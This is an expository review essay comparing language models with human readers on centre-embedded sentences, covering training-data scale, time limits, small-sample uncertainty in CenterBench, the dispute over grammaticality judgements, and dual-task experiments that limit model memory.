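All the language a person or model has met before a test is also preparation for it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) converts training text into years of human experience at 30,000 words a day. GPT-2's training equals about 730 years, and a small Llama 3.2 model's more than 800,000. At the same rate, the Italian LSTM's 80 million words equal about seven years. A large model's score therefore reflects both a different memory from a person's and far more experience, so we can't tell from it how either would affect a person's performance.

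### Time limits

Amouyal and colleagues counted late answers as wrong, so the human score mixes people who misunderstood the sentence with people who were still working it out. If everyone guessed between two possible answers and 35% of answers came too late, the score would be about 32% (0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32). If 20% came too late, the same score would mean that about 40% of the on-time answers were correct.

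The models could not run out of time. Amouyal and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so phrasing could not lower a model's score. Hardt required answers to match the expected wording exactly, so a model could be marked wrong for phrasing a correct answer differently.

Amouyal and colleagues' participants also had to answer from memory, while the models had access to the whole sentence. An LSTM would be more comparable to people in this respect.

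### How much eighteen answers can show

Madhusudan and colleagues included a small human pilot in CenterBench, using one plausible and one implausible sentence at each depth from 1 to 4. For each sentence, three people answered six questions about one of its nouns, and nobody saw more than one sentence. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83% at depth 1, 67% at depth 2, 39% at depth 3 and 72% at depth 4. Plausibility made no difference at depth 1, helped at depths 2 and 4, and hurt at depth 3. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this uneven pattern with the models' steady decline, and suggest that people may switch strategies when meaning and structure conflict.

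Each of those percentages comes from 18 answers, of which 15, 12, 7 and 13 were correct. If the answers were independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* based on *n* answers would be

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 18, the 95% margin of error is 23 percentage points. Using the observed rates for *p* instead, the 39% at depth 3 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 61%, and the 72% at depth 4 with one from about 52% to 93%.

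The real uncertainty is greater, because someone who misreads a sentence is likely to get several of its six questions wrong. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.3, the 18 answers would carry as much information as 18 / (1 + 5 × 0.3), or about 7, independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 37 points. The pilot also had only one plausible sentence at each depth, so an unusually easy sentence could explain the rise at depth 4. It is too small to show that people's accuracy follows a different curve from the models'.

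The models answered questions about 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth. Models without reasoning answered every question ten times, which makes each answer more reliable but adds no new sentences. Amouyal and colleagues' human score of 32% comes from 400 people and 40 sentences, which gives it a margin of about 5 points by the same formula. That margin covers only random variation, not the effect of late answers.

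### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Dentella and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT between November 2022 and February 2023. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about ten sentences for each of eight constructions, half of them ungrammatical. About three quarters of the models' answers were yes. Despite this bias toward yes, their accuracy on grammatical centre-embedded sentences was no better than chance. Across all constructions, their accuracy was 57%. People did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers less often when a sentence was repeated. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked human-like knowledge of grammar.

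Human accuracy on centre embedding, however, is a low standard. Participants in the same study judged only 47.1% of these sentences correctly, according to Hu and colleagues, who call this below chance. But even if all 1,000 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so people may have been guessing. We would expect this poor result given the missing-verb effect. One of the ungrammatical sentences, about a stolen trophy, lacks the verb "won", which belongs to the athlete in the middle clause.

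Hu and colleagues also argued that asking a model about grammar tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means, as well as whether it knows the grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature being tested, and counted a model as right if it gave the grammatical version the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding. The difference in surprisal between the two versions also correlated with how often people accepted a sentence, at −0.74 and −0.67 for the two GPT-3 models. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that these results strongly qualify Dentella and colleagues' conclusion.

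Comparing the total probabilities of whole sentences may be an unfair test of a model when one sentence is missing a verb. The grammatical sentence is longer, and each extra word lowers the total. A model could therefore assign the verb a high probability and still assign the incomplete sentence a higher total. Measuring surprisal at the word after the gap, as He and Frank did, avoids most of this problem.

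The wording of the question also affected the comparison. Dentella and colleagues let the models answer freely, while people pressed one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave models the same instructions as people and allowed only two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people across the eight constructions.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, accuse Hu and colleagues of a double standard, because people judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. They looked for a single surprisal cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other. For 13 other models, tested on this set of sentences and a larger one, the figure was between 55% and 61%.

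That test is also hard to interpret because a short ungrammatical sentence made of common words can easily be more probable than a long grammatical one made of rare words. A single cut-off would therefore fail even if a model's predictions followed every rule of grammar. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that paired sentences control for such differences, but reply that people can judge a sentence on its own. Their reply shows that probability is not a judgement of grammaticality, but the probabilities could still contain information about grammar.

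*Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) compares English speakers' acceptability judgements of centre-embedded sentences with surprisal from GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The speakers' judgements followed the rules of grammar. The models' surprisal differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but did not reproduce the sharp division in people's judgements. Wang suggests that the models treat rare structures as if they were ungrammatical. But surprisal has no built-in boundary between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so some mismatch with yes-or-no judgements is expected.

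Wang's participants were sensitive to grammar, while Dentella and colleagues' participants performed near chance. The choice of sentences could explain this difference, because how easily people spot an error in a nested sentence depends on which part is missing.

### Competence without human memory limits

Hardt compares a language model that has few memory limits to a vacuum chamber. Human memory limits may hide the rules of grammar, just as friction hides Newton's laws in everyday life. Hardt thinks GPT-4 still has some limits.

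Ziv and colleagues argue against the proposal that current language models are themselves good theories of human language. They say such a theory has to explain why nested sentences get harder with each level, and why a pronoun in the innermost clause makes them easier. A grammar that banned deep nesting would explain neither. People find "John ate apple the", which breaks a rule of English, wrong but not hard. Limited working memory explains why the difficulty of nested sentences grows gradually. Ziv and colleagues see no division between knowledge of language and working memory in current models, and no reason to think that more time or memory would change how the models handle nesting.

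Results from reasoning models count against that last point. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model something like extra time and a notepad, and it removed most of Claude's errors on the easy CenterBench questions at depth 6. A model that improves this way resembles Miller and Chomsky's device, which knows the whole grammar and needs only more memory to apply it. The resemblance is imperfect because developers also train models to reason, while the device was supposed to improve without further instruction.

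Most of the argument still stands. A model that correctly answers nearly every question about sentences nested to depth 2 cannot explain why people fail on them. Its success shows that a system can learn to interpret such sentences from text, but this supports Hardt's view only if the model uses a general rule rather than a shortcut that works on the test.

Ziv and colleagues also point out that a sentence can be grammatical but unlikely, such as one with double centre-embedding, or ungrammatical but fairly likely, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Language models directly provide only likelihoods. Ziv and colleagues doubt that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a better measure of grammaticality, since the answer still depends on whether "yes" or "no" is the likelier next word.

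### Giving models less memory

Researchers can test the role of memory more directly by restricting a model and checking whether it behaves more like people. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) describes several such attempts. Timkey and Linzen (2023) reduced the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier words. Others limited how much of the context a model could access, or trained it on less text. All these changes made models better at predicting human reading times. The forgetful model of Hahn and colleagues takes the same approach, and it also predicted the extra difficulty at depth 2.

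These restrictions usually produce separate models, so comparing them is much like comparing people with different memory capacities. Emura and Sugawara wanted to give a single model an extra task instead, so they adapted a standard test of human working memory in which people do sums while remembering words. The model received a sentence with arithmetic problems mixed in among its words, beginning for example "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and had to solve the sums and answer a question about the sentence. In one control condition it saw the same mixture but could ignore the sums, and in another it saw only the sentence.

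Some sentences described implausible events, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People with few mental resources to spare tend to read such a sentence as the more sensible event, a bartender blending a cocktail. Sums in the text had a similar effect on GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, lowering their accuracy on implausible sentences in most of the constructions tested, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 had as much trouble when they could ignore the sums, so the cluttered text may have been the cause, rather than the arithmetic.

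Emura and Sugawara also tested 33 people and kept the data from the 14 who met the same accuracy requirements as the models. These participants' accuracy was 2.5 points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones when they saw the sentence alone, 3.5 points lower when they ignored the sums, and 6.4 points lower when they solved them. The sample was too small for a statistical test.

The results suggest that extra work can push some models towards plausible interpretations. They do not show whether it also gives models a human-like limit on nesting, because none of the test sentences contained a centre-embedded clause. To test that, researchers would have to add the sums to sentences of depths 1 and 2, then check whether accuracy drops sharply at depth 2 and whether errors are most common on the middle verb.
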